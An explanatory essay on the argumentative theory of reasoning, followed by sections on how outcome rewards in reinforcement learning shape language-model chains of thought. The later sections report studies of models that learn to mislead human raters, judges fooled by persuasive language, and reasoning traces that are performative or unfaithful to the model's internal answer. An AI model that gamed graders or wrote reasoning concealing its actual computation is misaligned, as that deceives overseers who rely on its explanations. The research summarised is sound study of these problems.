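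Experienced professionals are a harder test than students. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) followed 481 American lawyers who had cases set for trial. Each named a minimum goal and estimated the chance of achieving it. Compared with the actual outcomes, the estimates were overconfident, and lawyers with more years in practice were no better calibrated. Some of the lawyers had listed reasons why they might fall short, which made no difference. One explanation is that preparing for trial had already led them to think about the other side's arguments. Another is that one-sided evidence is only part of the cause of overconfidence. *Known Unknowns* (2015) focuses on the information people know they lack. A lawyer can list every weakness in her case and still overestimate how much she knows about what a witness will say.

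In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants rated a supplier whose past scores were high. Considering the opposite lowered the cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 and the stated chance of using the supplier again from 74% to 68%, but the service rating hardly changed. The effects on cost and reuse pass only a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it assumes the direction of the difference in advance.

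Asking people to explain a policy is a related remedy, but its reported effect has failed to replicate. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became more moderate after trying to explain step by step how a complex policy works, which exposed how little they knew. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered attempts to repeat this finding, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. The argumentative theory gives some reason to expect these results, because a supporter can describe how a policy works without considering any argument against it.

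### Training people to think critically

A more ambitious remedy is to teach people to avoid these errors permanently. The main difficulty is getting them to apply the training to problems unlike those they practised. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with feedback on their calibration after every session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, which suggests that people had learned to state lower confidence. According to Koriat and colleagues, the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, even when the answer format was the same.

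Expertise can be just as narrow. Axt and To cite research showing that weather forecasters, who predict rain very accurately, were more likely than university students to be overconfident about general knowledge. Professional philosophers were influenced as much as anyone else by the order in which they read moral problems. Training in logic helped only when people both learned abstract rules and practised on examples.

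Some results are more encouraging. In one programme, people made a biased judgment, received feedback on how biased it was, and watched experts explain the error. They then showed less confirmation bias on a new problem, and a follow-up found that the method also reduced other biases. Business students who had already taken the training did better on a case study that usually provokes confirmation bias. A short online version, described in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, has people answer three trick questions, read why their answers were right or wrong, and write down what they learned. It raised their scores on a test of similar trick questions, but people who expect a trick are on their guard, and they seldom are in an argument about politics.

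Axt and To conclude that the evidence on training is mixed. They write that training works when trainees have plenty of practice, a clear measure of success and feedback on the particular task, and when they admit that they need to learn. Many jobs don't offer these conditions. A hiring manager, for instance, never finds out how the applicants she rejected would have done.

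## Is arguing what reasoning evolved for?

Training people to look for objections may be hard because natural selection shaped them to argue, or only because old habits are hard to change. We can't tell which from the experiments, but a reader can accept most of what Mercier and Sperber say about reasoning without accepting their account of its origin. There is good evidence that people look mostly for reasons that support their own side, and that discussion helps when someone can show that an answer is right. Most of the theory's critics object to the historical claim that reasoning evolved and persisted mainly because it helped people argue.

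Mercier (2012), in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, explains which findings can separate the theory from the classical view, on which reasoning exists to correct intuitions. Good reasoning in groups is weak evidence for the theory, because the classical view gives no reason to expect groups to reason badly. Poor reasoning by people working alone is better evidence, since reasoning that exists to correct an individual's intuitions should work without a group. It is also useful evidence when people choose a worse option that is easy to justify, because both theories predict the same choice when the justifiable option is the best one. Mercier admits that researchers find poor outcomes easier to publish, so the literature probably exaggerates how often reasoning fails.

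These findings count against the classical view, but they may not count against other rivals. Suppose the probability that people fail when reasoning alone is 0.9 under the argumentative theory and 0.3 under the classical view. Observing the failure then triples the odds of the argumentative theory against the classical one. Now consider a rival theory in which reasoning began in conversation and later came to serve private thought, and suppose the probability of failure under it is 0.8. The same observation raises the argumentative theory's odds against this rival by only an eighth.

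### Reasoning for oneself

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the 2011 article with two dozen short commentaries and a reply, and several commentators defended a rival theory of this kind. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, agrees that people often use reasoning to justify an intuitive answer, and allows that it may have evolved for argument. But he thinks it later took on another use, reflecting on what to do, a change biologists call exaptation. On his account, the mental abilities people share with other animals lead them to repeat whatever worked before, which is little help with a new problem. Humans can also imagine the consequences of something they have never tried. His example is that politicians have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they foresaw the result. He adds that people with higher general intelligence solve new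 problems better, which he thinks a theory of specialised mechanisms leaves out.

Mercier and Sperber reply that foresight may depend more on imagination and simulation than on reasoning, which they define narrowly as constructing or evaluating arguments. Planning, imagination and strategic thinking could be separate mechanisms that share resources such as working memory, which would explain why people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. This reply protects the theory but narrows it, because it leaves much of deliberate thought to other mechanisms. It also doesn't address the evidence Evans cites that people working on the four-card task sometimes leave out a card that first attracted them because they can find no justification for it. They are reasoning in the narrow sense with nobody to persuade, and Evans counts this as a benefit.

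Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, offer a different compromise, based on the ideas of the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. They see private reasoning as conversation that people have learned to hold in their heads, mainly to think things through. They argue that if reasoning were for persuading, discussion should make people defend their views more cleverly, whereas in experiments people change their minds and find the truth. But they concede that a one-sided search for reasons fits the argumentative theory better, since someone thinking a question through has no good reason to prefer support for her first guess.

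Mercier and Sperber say the point about changing minds rests on a misunderstanding, because they think reasoning evolved partly to let listeners accept good reasons. They also argue that private reasoning's resemblance to a dialogue is a sign of what reasoning is mainly for. A programmer designing a machine to reason by itself would not choose that structure, they say, and most such programs do without it. However, the Vygotskian account also predicts this structure, because it says people learn to reason by talking. Deanna Kuhn's commentary describes relevant evidence. Her team had young adolescents debate serious issues by computer for several months. Afterwards the pupils wrote better essays, alone and on a new topic, than a matched group at the same school, and more often discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both sides.

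A machine can also use arguments in its own reasoning. John Fox, an engineer at Oxford, builds programs that help doctors make decisions. His early programs, based on logic and probability, could not reassess their earlier conclusions because they kept no record of the grounds for them. His later ones store each claim with its grounds and a qualifier, which records how far the grounds support or oppose the claim, and then weigh the arguments for and against each diagnosis or treatment. Fox does not present this as evidence about human psychology, but it suggests that representing reasons is useful to an agent working alone. However, his programs weigh both sides, which people thinking alone seldom do.

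The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks the bias may help the individual too. A person's plans are more useful if she sticks to them, so she may collect reasons for a decision to keep herself from abandoning it later. Mercier and Sperber answer that if weak resolve had been a serious problem, natural selection would have strengthened resolve directly, and that bolstering a decision probably does more harm than good. Their first point is unconvincing, because natural selection often adapts what already exists. They also grant that reasoning may have additional functions. People use their mouths to play wind instruments, but an extra use becomes a biological function only if it contributes to fitness, and its importance depends on the size of that contribution. Nobody can now measure how much private thought contributed to the fitness of early humans.

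The same result can support both sides. In an experiment that Mercier and Sperber discuss, people chose between a small heart-shaped chocolate and a larger one shaped like a cockroach. Most took the cockroach, apparently because it is hard to justify choosing less chocolate. Mercier and Sperber call this the wrong choice, since disgust would spoil the pleasure of eating it. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran reply that if our ancestors had faced a similar choice, those who reasoned would have done better. Whether reasoning harms decisions like this one therefore depends on whether we judge them by present enjoyment or by what would have helped our ancestors survive.

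### Status, alliances and joint action

In other rival theories, reasoning also evolved for social life, but people gained something different from it. Jean-Louis Dessalles, a French researcher on language and reasoning, asks what a speaker gains by correcting someone else's beliefs, since natural selection does not favour a trait just because it improves the group's knowledge. He proposes that people reason to display their ability to detect lies and errors. A person who publicly exposes a contradiction gains status, and the person accused keeps her status if she can show that there was no contradiction. This would explain why people look for flaws in other people's arguments and support for their own, and why they argue so much about trivial things.

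Mercier and Sperber answer that they never relied on benefits to the group. A speaker argues for what she gains from others believing, and what she argues for is often true, because people who act together all gain from accurate information. Mercier and Sperber also use the quality of everyday arguments to test the idea that people reason to impress others. Someone who wanted to impress people would look for the best argument she could find, but people usually settle for the first adequate one. Reasoning, they write, is "more like a crow's than a peacock's tail". This is one of their better replies, because the two accounts predict different behaviour and researchers observe the behaviour their account predicts.

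David Pietraszewski, a psychologist at Yale, suggests that people argue partly to show whose side they are on. If so, who is speaking should matter as much as what they say. Mercier and Sperber grant that polarization, which they had treated mostly as a failing, may help people mark their allegiances. But they doubt that this is a function of reasoning itself, and attribute it to wider social abilities that use arguments. The evidence on Pietraszewski's prediction is mixed. Distrust of the source made no difference in Trouche, Shao and Mercier's experiment, but the dissenter's sincerity mattered in Nemeth's.

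In 2016 the philosopher Andy Norman proposed that reasoning evolved to align people's intentions, so that they could think alike and act together. This is close to the argumentative theory, whose usual examples also involve people with a shared task, such as a driver and a passenger choosing a route. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. For Mercier and Sperber, arguments let people pass information to listeners who would not take it on trust, whereas for Norman the purpose of arguing is to reach a shared outlook. An experiment could test the difference by having pairs of people disagree about a fact and telling only half of the pairs that they will have to act on it together. Norman's account predicts that those pairs will argue more and settle for any conclusion both can act on. The argumentative theory predicts that people will also want good reasons before they accept a claim they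 don't need to act on.

Some commentators look beyond small groups to culture as a whole. Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Nathan DeWall, for instance, argue that people who reason together build up knowledge over generations. Mercier and Sperber agree, but they do not think reasoning evolved for that purpose. They point out that most arguments concern local questions, such as who forgot to close the door or whether to take the bus, and that the answers never spread.

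### Other uses for rationalization and bias

Mercier and Sperber regard reasons given after the fact as justifications for other people. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in 2020 that they can also be useful to the person who produces them. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which may contain useful information they have never put into words. People can make that information available for planning by asking which beliefs and desires would have made their action sensible, and then adopting them. For example, a woman who always avoids a certain path after dark may conclude that it is dangerous. She may be right even though danger was not a conscious reason for her habit, and she can now warn a friend or choose a safer place to live.

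Cushman and Mercier and Sperber agree that rationalizations do not cause the actions they explain, so evidence of rationalization alone cannot decide between the two accounts. Cushman's account implies that a good rationalization should tend to identify what the habit behind the action was good for, even when nobody asks, while the argumentative theory implies that it should suit the audience. The choice blindness experiments show that people will explain choices they never made, and these explanations cannot extract information from a choice the experimenter invented. This does not refute Cushman, since a mechanism can be useful and still fail when people are deceived.

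Myside bias may have other uses. The philosopher Uwe Peters has suggested that it helps people make the social world match their beliefs about it. A teacher who is convinced that a pupil is gifted may notice every sign of promise and encourage him until he does well, so that her initially biased belief becomes accurate. This explanation works only for beliefs that can affect the thing they are about, so it cannot explain why people defend their views on whether the death penalty deters murder.

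The psychologist Keith Stanovich has found that people's myside bias depends little on their intelligence, and he links it to how strongly they hold the belief in question. Mercier and Sperber cite his work to show that the bias affects nearly everyone, as they would expect if it had evolved to serve argument. But strong convictions might produce the bias even if natural selection didn't favor it, just as query theory explains it as a by-product of memory. The fact that nearly everyone has the bias is therefore not enough to show that it evolved for a purpose.

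### Whether people argue well

The theory depends on people being competent at arguing, and the philosopher Maralee Harrell thinks untrained people are not. She separates an argument's content (whether its premises are true) from its structure (how the premises support the conclusion). In her studies, college students could pick out the conclusion of a simple argument but, without prompting, struggled to find the premises or say how they supported it. She adds that people mistake harmless repetition for circular reasoning, and that students improve with training even in courses that matter to them, so low motivation cannot fully explain their poor performance.

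The psychologist Christopher Wolfe also cites experiments by Anne Britt and her colleagues in which only about 35% of college students could identify the main claims and reasons in arguments, 37% failed to reject arguments that offered no support, and 65% wrote essays that gave no reason for their claim.

Mercier and Sperber reply that most of this research tests knowledge about arguments rather than the ability to argue. People can argue well without being able to label premises, just as they can speak fluently without knowing what a verb is. They also dispute some of Harrell's examples. She objects that observers put the burden of proof on whoever speaks first, but they point out that the first speaker in that experiment opened with a contentious claim about abortion, which observers could reasonably expect the speaker to defend. The comparison with language is a fair answer to the results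 on labelling, but people who accept arguments with no support are failing to evaluate them, which the theory says people do well. Mercier and Sperber would add that people judge more strictly when they care about a conclusion and disagree with it.

James Uleman and his colleagues object that it is circular to conclude from persuasion experiments that people recognize strong arguments, because researchers choose the strong arguments by testing beforehand which ones people find strong. Mercier and Sperber answer that the arguments themselves also differ in quality. In Petty and Cacioppo's study, one strong argument for a compulsory exam was that graduates of schools with such exams earn more when they start work, and a weak one was that the exams are a tradition dating back to the ancient Greeks. The first gives students a better reason to want the exam.

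Wolfe's own experiments raise a harder question, whether one-sided arguments persuade people. He and Britt assigned people to write essays for or against an unpopular proposal and let them read texts on both sides. The writers read both, but many left the opposing side out of their essays, as often when arguing against their own opinion as when arguing for it. Yet readers agreed more with essays that stated and rebutted an opposing point, and thought better of their authors. If the bias evolved because it helps people convince others, it should not make their arguments less convincing.

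Mercier and Sperber argue that the experimenters gave the writers the arguments against their own view, and so spared them the part of the task that the bias makes hard, which is thinking of those arguments. They add that writing essays is no more a basic skill of argument than writing novels is a basic skill of language. This is plausible, since an opponent in conversation raises the objections herself, but it needs a test with live arguments, to see whether a speaker who anticipates objections still does better than one who waits for them.

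Santibáñez Yáñez (2012), in *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, criticizes the theory more broadly from the standpoint of argumentation studies, the field that examines debate, informal logic and rhetoric. He says it neglects the norms that make a discussion reasonable, the commitments speakers take on, and defeasible reasoning, in which people rightly withdraw a conclusion when they learn something new. He adds that it has no account of strategy, so it cannot distinguish an expert who omits the case against her view out of bias from one who does so as a tactic. He also asks how reasoning could have evolved to supply good reasons if speakers make little effort and audiences accept merely decent ones.

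Mercier answers part of this by pointing out that in a back-and-forth conversation, a listener's objections make up for the speaker's laziness. He agrees that many questions from argumentation studies remain open. A theory of why people argue need not say how they ought to argue, but if it claims that people argue well, it needs a standard for doing so. Mercier and Sperber mostly judge an argument by whether it survives objections from a listener who disagrees. This standard usually favours the truth on problems with a provable answer, but in politics it may favour the side with the more skilful speaker.

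### What would count against the theory

Mercier and Sperber expected critics to call their theory a "just so story", an evolutionary explanation that fits the facts but can't be tested. They responded with predictions about how people reason today, so some results could count against the theory, and a few have come close to doing so.

One objection concerns when people reason. Mercier and Sperber expect people to reason in real or anticipated arguments. They count this as an advantage over dual-process theories, which they claim have no principled account of what triggers reasoning. But the psychologist Wim De Neys reports that people slow down on problems where the intuitive answer conflicts with logic, even though nobody is arguing with them. Brain areas that detect conflict also become active when people give the illogical answer. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball found that people spend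 longest on syllogisms with a believable but invalid conclusion. People who wanted only support for their beliefs should accept these quickly. In their data, people who took longer over them also gave more correct answers overall, which suggests that some people were checking a conclusion they liked.

Mercier and Sperber reply that participants were following instructions to be logical, and that most still failed even though the problems need little computation. They also accept that people can learn some control over their own bias, and suggest that the roughly 10% who solve the card task alone have done so. But if instructions are enough to start people reasoning, the theory's predictions about when people will reason are less precise than Mercier and Sperber claim.

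The prediction that people evaluate arguments fairly has come closest to failing, and Mercier and Sperber defend it by treating biased evaluation as argument production. Mercier's second explanation for why people reject good arguments against a view they are committed to is that a separate mechanism makes them keep their opinions so that others won't think them unreliable. Either explanation may be right in a particular case, but having both makes the prediction even harder to test.

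The definition of reasoning can have the same effect. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb found, as Simonson had, that the attraction effect grew stronger when people had to justify their choice to others. It disappeared when Connolly and Reb prompted people to think about regret, which they interpret as a demand to justify the choice to oneself. Mercier and Sperber reply that mechanisms for avoiding regret do not count as reasoning under their definition. But if people in that experiment were weighing reasons in private, then private reasoning improved their choices.

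The theory has also changed. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces how Mercier and Sperber first presented their account as a dual-process theory of their own, then in the 2017 book rejected the assumption that intuition and reasoning come from two different kinds of mechanism. Mercier had already moved in this direction by 2012. He pointed out that searching a crowd for a face is slow and effortful even though it uses a fast, automatic ability, and that people in an argument often find reasons quickly and easily. In a 2018 review, Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford thought the book made a good case for treating reasoning as a kind of intuition, but questioned in what sense reasoning is a module, meaning a specialised mechanism. Whether it is specialised matters to the evolutionary claim, because a general ability that people also use to argue would be weaker evidence of selection for argument.

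The book gives reasoning a second function, justifying oneself, which makes the theory harder to refute. Reasoning could now serve either to persuade an audience or to conform to it, as Tetlock's participants did. To make a prediction, Mercier and Sperber would have to say in advance which of the two they expect in a given situation.

Even if every prediction about present behaviour came true, people might have learned to reason this way by arguing with one another, rather than evolved to do so. John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky object that Mercier and Sperber show only that argument improves reasoning, when they need to show that reasoning as people do it improves argument. They say that to show the foot evolved for walking, one must show that a foot of a different shape would walk better or worse, not that walking strengthens the foot. A comparable experiment would train some speakers to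 look for reasons on both sides, leave others as one-sided as most people are, and have both groups argue in person with opponents who disagree. If the even-handed speakers regularly persuaded more people for the same effort, the myside bias would look like a defect in how people argue, and the theory would lose its main evidence that reasoning is built for argument.

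## How training on rewarded answers shapes a chain of thought

Developers choose the reward used to train a language model, and researchers can repeat the training with a different one. Nobody can rerun human evolution in this way to see which way of arguing it would have favoured. The mathematics of training shows that an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, also affects the chain of thought.

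### One round of training

In each round, the model responds to a prompt *x* with a chain of thought *c* and an answer *a*, sampling each token from the probabilities it computes. The grader scores only the answer, giving a reward R(*a*) of, say, 1 or 0, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters θ.

The size and direction of the adjustment depend on how the expected reward changes with θ. The probability that the model writes *c* and then *a* is a product, so the expected reward is

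J(θ) = Σ p(c|x) p(a|x,c) R(a),

summed over all possible chains and answers. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Therefore

∇J = E[ R(a) × (∇log p(c|x) + ∇log p(a|x,c)) ].

The two terms in the inner brackets are the directions to move the parameters to make this chain and this answer more probable. R(*a*) multiplies both, so a right answer raises the probability of the chain that came before it, even though the grader never received the chain. *REAL* (2026) describes this as treating the whole response as a single action, with the reward as a weight on the update.

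Crediting the chain makes sense because it can affect which answer follows. Let V(*c*) be the probability that the model earns the reward after writing chain *c* in response to prompt *x*. The chain's share of the gradient is E[V(c) ∇log p(c|x)]. If V were the same for every chain, this average would be zero, because the probabilities of all chains add up to 1, so they cannot all rise at once. Over many samples, training therefore favours a chain only if it leads to a rewarded answer more often than the model's other chains do on average.

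In practice, each update uses only a few samples. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The method samples several responses to one prompt and credits each with its reward minus the group's average. If six out of eight responses are right, each right one gets 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. They prove that under an outcome reward every token in a response gets the same credit, so an irrelevant opening sentence gets as much credit per token as the step that solved the problem. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) calls this a key limitation of the method and proposes giving more credit to steps whose information is used in later reasoning.

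### A toy example

Suppose that a model writes only two kinds of chain. In a computing chain, it works the problem out and gives the result. In a defending chain, it starts from a first guess and writes reasons for it. Let *q* be the share of computing chains, and let a single parameter θ control it through q = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If computing chains earn the reward with probability V₁ and defending chains with probability V₂, then

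dJ/dθ = q(1 − q)(V₁ − V₂).

The numbers in this example are all invented. On an easy question, both kinds of chain always end in the right answer. On a hard one, computing gives the right answer 80% of the time, while the first guess is right only 20% of the time. 75% of first guesses are the same tempting wrong answer, like 10 cents for the price of the ball. The last row of the table uses the hard question with a careless grader that accepts both the tempting answer and the right one.

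| Question and grader | Computing chains rewarded | Defending chains rewarded | dJ/dθ when q = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Hard question, accurate grader | 80% | 20% | +0.15 |
| Hard question, careless grader | 80% | 95% | −0.04 |

Easy questions don't push the model either way, so it keeps whatever habit it had. The same happens in real training. Mishra and colleagues show that a prompt contributes nothing to the update when the sampled responses are all right or all wrong.

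When questions are hard and the grader is accurate, training comes to favor chains that compute the answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies an extreme case. The model receives the shuffled links of two separate paths and a starting point, and has to name the last point on the path that begins there. No single step can produce the answer. According to the paper's full title, the result holds "only with the right data".

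With the careless grader, defending chains become more common even though they are usually wrong. The model earns the reward by giving an answer the grader accepts. The grader never sees the reasons and would give the same reward if they were nonsense, so the chains do not persuade it. Something similar can happen when a model finds a shortcut to the reward. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), standard training can raise the reward while the model's chains include too little about the shortcuts it used.

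The example leaves out a third possibility, that the model computes the answer in its internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network) and writes unrelated text. That text would receive the same reward as a chain of thought that accurately described the computation.

### Graders that read the explanation

If the reward also depends on the chain, the grader becomes an audience for it. V(*c*) then includes the chain's effect on the grader, so a wrong answer with convincing reasons can get a higher reward than a right answer with clumsy ones.

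Developers trained earlier chatbots largely by rewarding responses that people approved of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared this kind of reward with one for correctness alone, on question answering and programming. Training on approval increased people's approval, and how often they accepted wrong answers, much more than training on correctness did. Training on correctness made the models more accurate, but people approved of their responses only slightly more, or even less. On the question-answering task, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often marked themselves as unsure.

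That study is two years old. For mathematics and code, developers now often reward answers that a program can check. Where no answer key exists, they often use another language model as the judge. These judges can also be persuaded. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 of them by adding persuasive language to solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks. All 14 were susceptible, and often gave inflated scores to wrong solutions. Having them compare two solutions side by side did not remove the bias. The experiment shows that persuasive language would increase a model's reward, but not that a model would learn to use it during training.

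Yue and Vance (2026) studied what a model carries over from its grader to new questions in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, two small models answered factual questions or said "I don't know". They earned a reward of 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". The language-model judges received only short answers, so the experiment does not test explanations.

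When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the model learned to give that answer to that question, but this had little effect on new questions. A judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. The form of an answer carried over much more easily. In all eight runs, models trained by graders that rewarded long answers also gave longer answers to new questions. Persuasive style is also part of an answer's form, so a model trained by a judge that reads explanations would probably use that style on new questions, even if it didn't repeat particular false claims.

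A judge's doubts about a whole category of questions also carry over to the model. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused 98% of the questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly, though none of them had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had changed how often it answered much more than its ability to answer.

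Outcome rewards don't pressure a model to write its chain of thought for a reader, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports some benefit from this. On a narrow test of faithfulness, which checks whether a model mentions a cue that influenced its answer, models trained with outcome rewards did better than models trained by graders that evaluate the chain. But the survey also reports that faithfulness rises early in outcome-based training and then levels off well short of the maximum.

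### Answers that settle early

The toy example implies that on easy questions the chain may contribute nothing to the answer. To test this in real models, researchers need to find when the answer stops changing. One method is forced answering, in which they cut the chain off partway, add the marker that ends the model's thinking, and make the model answer at once. If it gives the same answer as it does after the full chain, the rest of the chain was not needed to reach that answer.

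In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined forced answering with two other methods to study DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its activations partway through the chain. They also had another language model, the monitor, read the chain so far and say which answer the chain was heading towards, or that it was too early to tell. They told the monitor not to solve the question itself.

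The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a benchmark that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering often predicted the final answer from the start of the chain, well before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues call a chain "performative" when the model already has high internal confidence in an answer but keeps writing what reads like step-by-step reasoning without disclosing that confidence.

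To measure this, they divided each chain into 5% stretches and calculated how fast each method's accuracy rose in each stretch. The table shows the average difference between the monitor's rate and each other method's rate. A figure near zero means the written text and the model's internal state gain information about the answer at about the same pace. The figures compare rates of improvement, so they do not show how far apart the accuracies were.

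| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

One of their examples is a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the first step, and its reading stayed the same throughout. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about the programming language Python, the probe at first gave the highest probability to an answer that was right for an older version. The probe's top answer changed when R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, so the text and the internal state changed together.

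A chain with a large gap can still be true. A teacher who knows the answer and explains it from the beginning would produce the same gap, because the monitor can't identify the answer until the text points to it. But the text doesn't show that the answer was available early. Boppana and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers are truthful and relevant, and say neither too much nor too little. An outcome reward usually favours text that is on topic and not blatantly false, because such text helps the model reach the right answer, but it does not favour brevity or early disclosure. They add that R1's training used a more complicated reward, so R1 is not a pure example of outcome-based training.

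They also found that R1 wrote changes of mind less often in chains where the probe was confident throughout. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization in 2.0% of the steps in these chains, compared with 4.5% in the others. But within a chain, these steps did not consistently come just before or just after a shift in the probe's reading.

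### Before and after the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the exact sentence at which the answer settles. They forced an answer after every sentence of a chain and recorded the model's confidence *p* in it. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest increase,

i* = argmax (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁).

In OpenAI's smaller model gpt-oss-20b, on a set of mathematics problems, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so one sentence usually made most of the difference. The position of that sentence varied by model. Across four benchmarks, Google's gemma-4-26B settled on its answer after 13–23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues call the text after that point "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting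 it.

They checked this on gpt-oss-20b by changing numbers in its chains of thought for competition mathematics problems by up to five in either direction, then forcing an answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, 27% and 72% of the answers stayed the same, respectively.

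The comparison is a little uneven. When the researchers altered the text before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had no undamaged text to recover from. When they altered the later text, they left the earlier part intact. Changing half of the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers, and Scalena and colleagues warn that this text may serve purposes their test cannot detect, such as helping with follow-up questions.

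Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' conclusion that changes of mind are genuine, but the two teams made different comparisons. Boppana and colleagues compared whole chains and found less hesitation in the confident ones, whereas Scalena and colleagues compared parts of the same chain. Frequent hesitation is therefore a sign that the question was hard for the model, but it doesn't show when the model's answer settled.

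### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues think whether an answer settles early depends mainly on the task's difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues think the model's family matters more.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which chains each team studied. To keep only chains that made a difference, Scalena and colleagues dropped those for questions the model could answer correctly without one, and those that raised its confidence in the answer by less than 0.5. This removed the easiest questions, on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text. The model needed to write something to answer the remaining questions, so the teams measured different things. Scalena and colleagues mostly measured how long a model keeps writing after it has what it needs, which could well be a habit from its training.

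Each team's results also partly support the other's conclusion. R1 and GPT-OSS differed a good deal on the same GPQA-Diamond questions (0.012 against 0.227). Scalena and colleagues found that chains in which gpt-oss-20b first became confident in a different answer were more than twice as long as the rest, so the model does write more on problems it has trouble with.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on seven benchmarks without dropping the easy questions. At each step of a chain, the researchers checked whether the right answer had become probable inside the model and whether it had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches they classified, 58% came from steps where the internal measure hardly changed while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy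 almost unchanged.

Li and colleagues conclude that the benchmark matters more than the model, which seems closer to Boppana and colleagues' view. But on one benchmark of difficult knowledge questions, agreement ranged from 0.13 in one model to 0.92 in another, so neither factor is enough on its own. The deciding factor is probably whether a particular model can answer a particular question without writing anything down. Boppana and colleagues' tests of smaller versions of R1 support this. The same MMLU questions were harder for the smaller models, which showed less of a gap on them.

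Small models also commonly settle on an answer early when the task is easy enough for them. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, give an answer after every sentence of its reasoning, on tasks that included choosing which software tool to use. The answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Stopping it early saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. This small loss could mean that later text occasionally corrects an answer, or that the method sometimes stopped the model too soon.

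### Chains before and after training

These researchers all studied finished models, so their results can't show that outcome rewards made the answers settle early. Li and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had further trained using R1. With the extra training, the average agreement between text and internal state stayed almost the same in the smallest pair (0.72 in both), rose from 0.50 to 0.56 in the middle pair, and fell from 0.66 to 0.56 in the largest. So models keep writing after their answer has settled even without training as reasoning models. The extra training also combined several methods, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of rewards in particular.

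In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its chains before and after training. To measure how much the answer depended on the chain, they cut the chain at every token, compared the probability of the final answer at each cut with its probability after the full chain, and averaged the differences. A score of 0 means that the chain made no difference. To measure whether the chain contained enough to work out the answer, they deleted the answer from it and gave it to another model, with and without the question. The chain counted as sufficient if that model gave the same answer both times.

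The importance of the chain fell during training on 19 of the 40 puzzles, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 puzzles, importance ended below 0.1. Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without writing a chain. On the puzzles where importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, this version did about as well as the one that wrote chains, scoring about 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. On the others, the version that wrote chains ended 0.18 higher.

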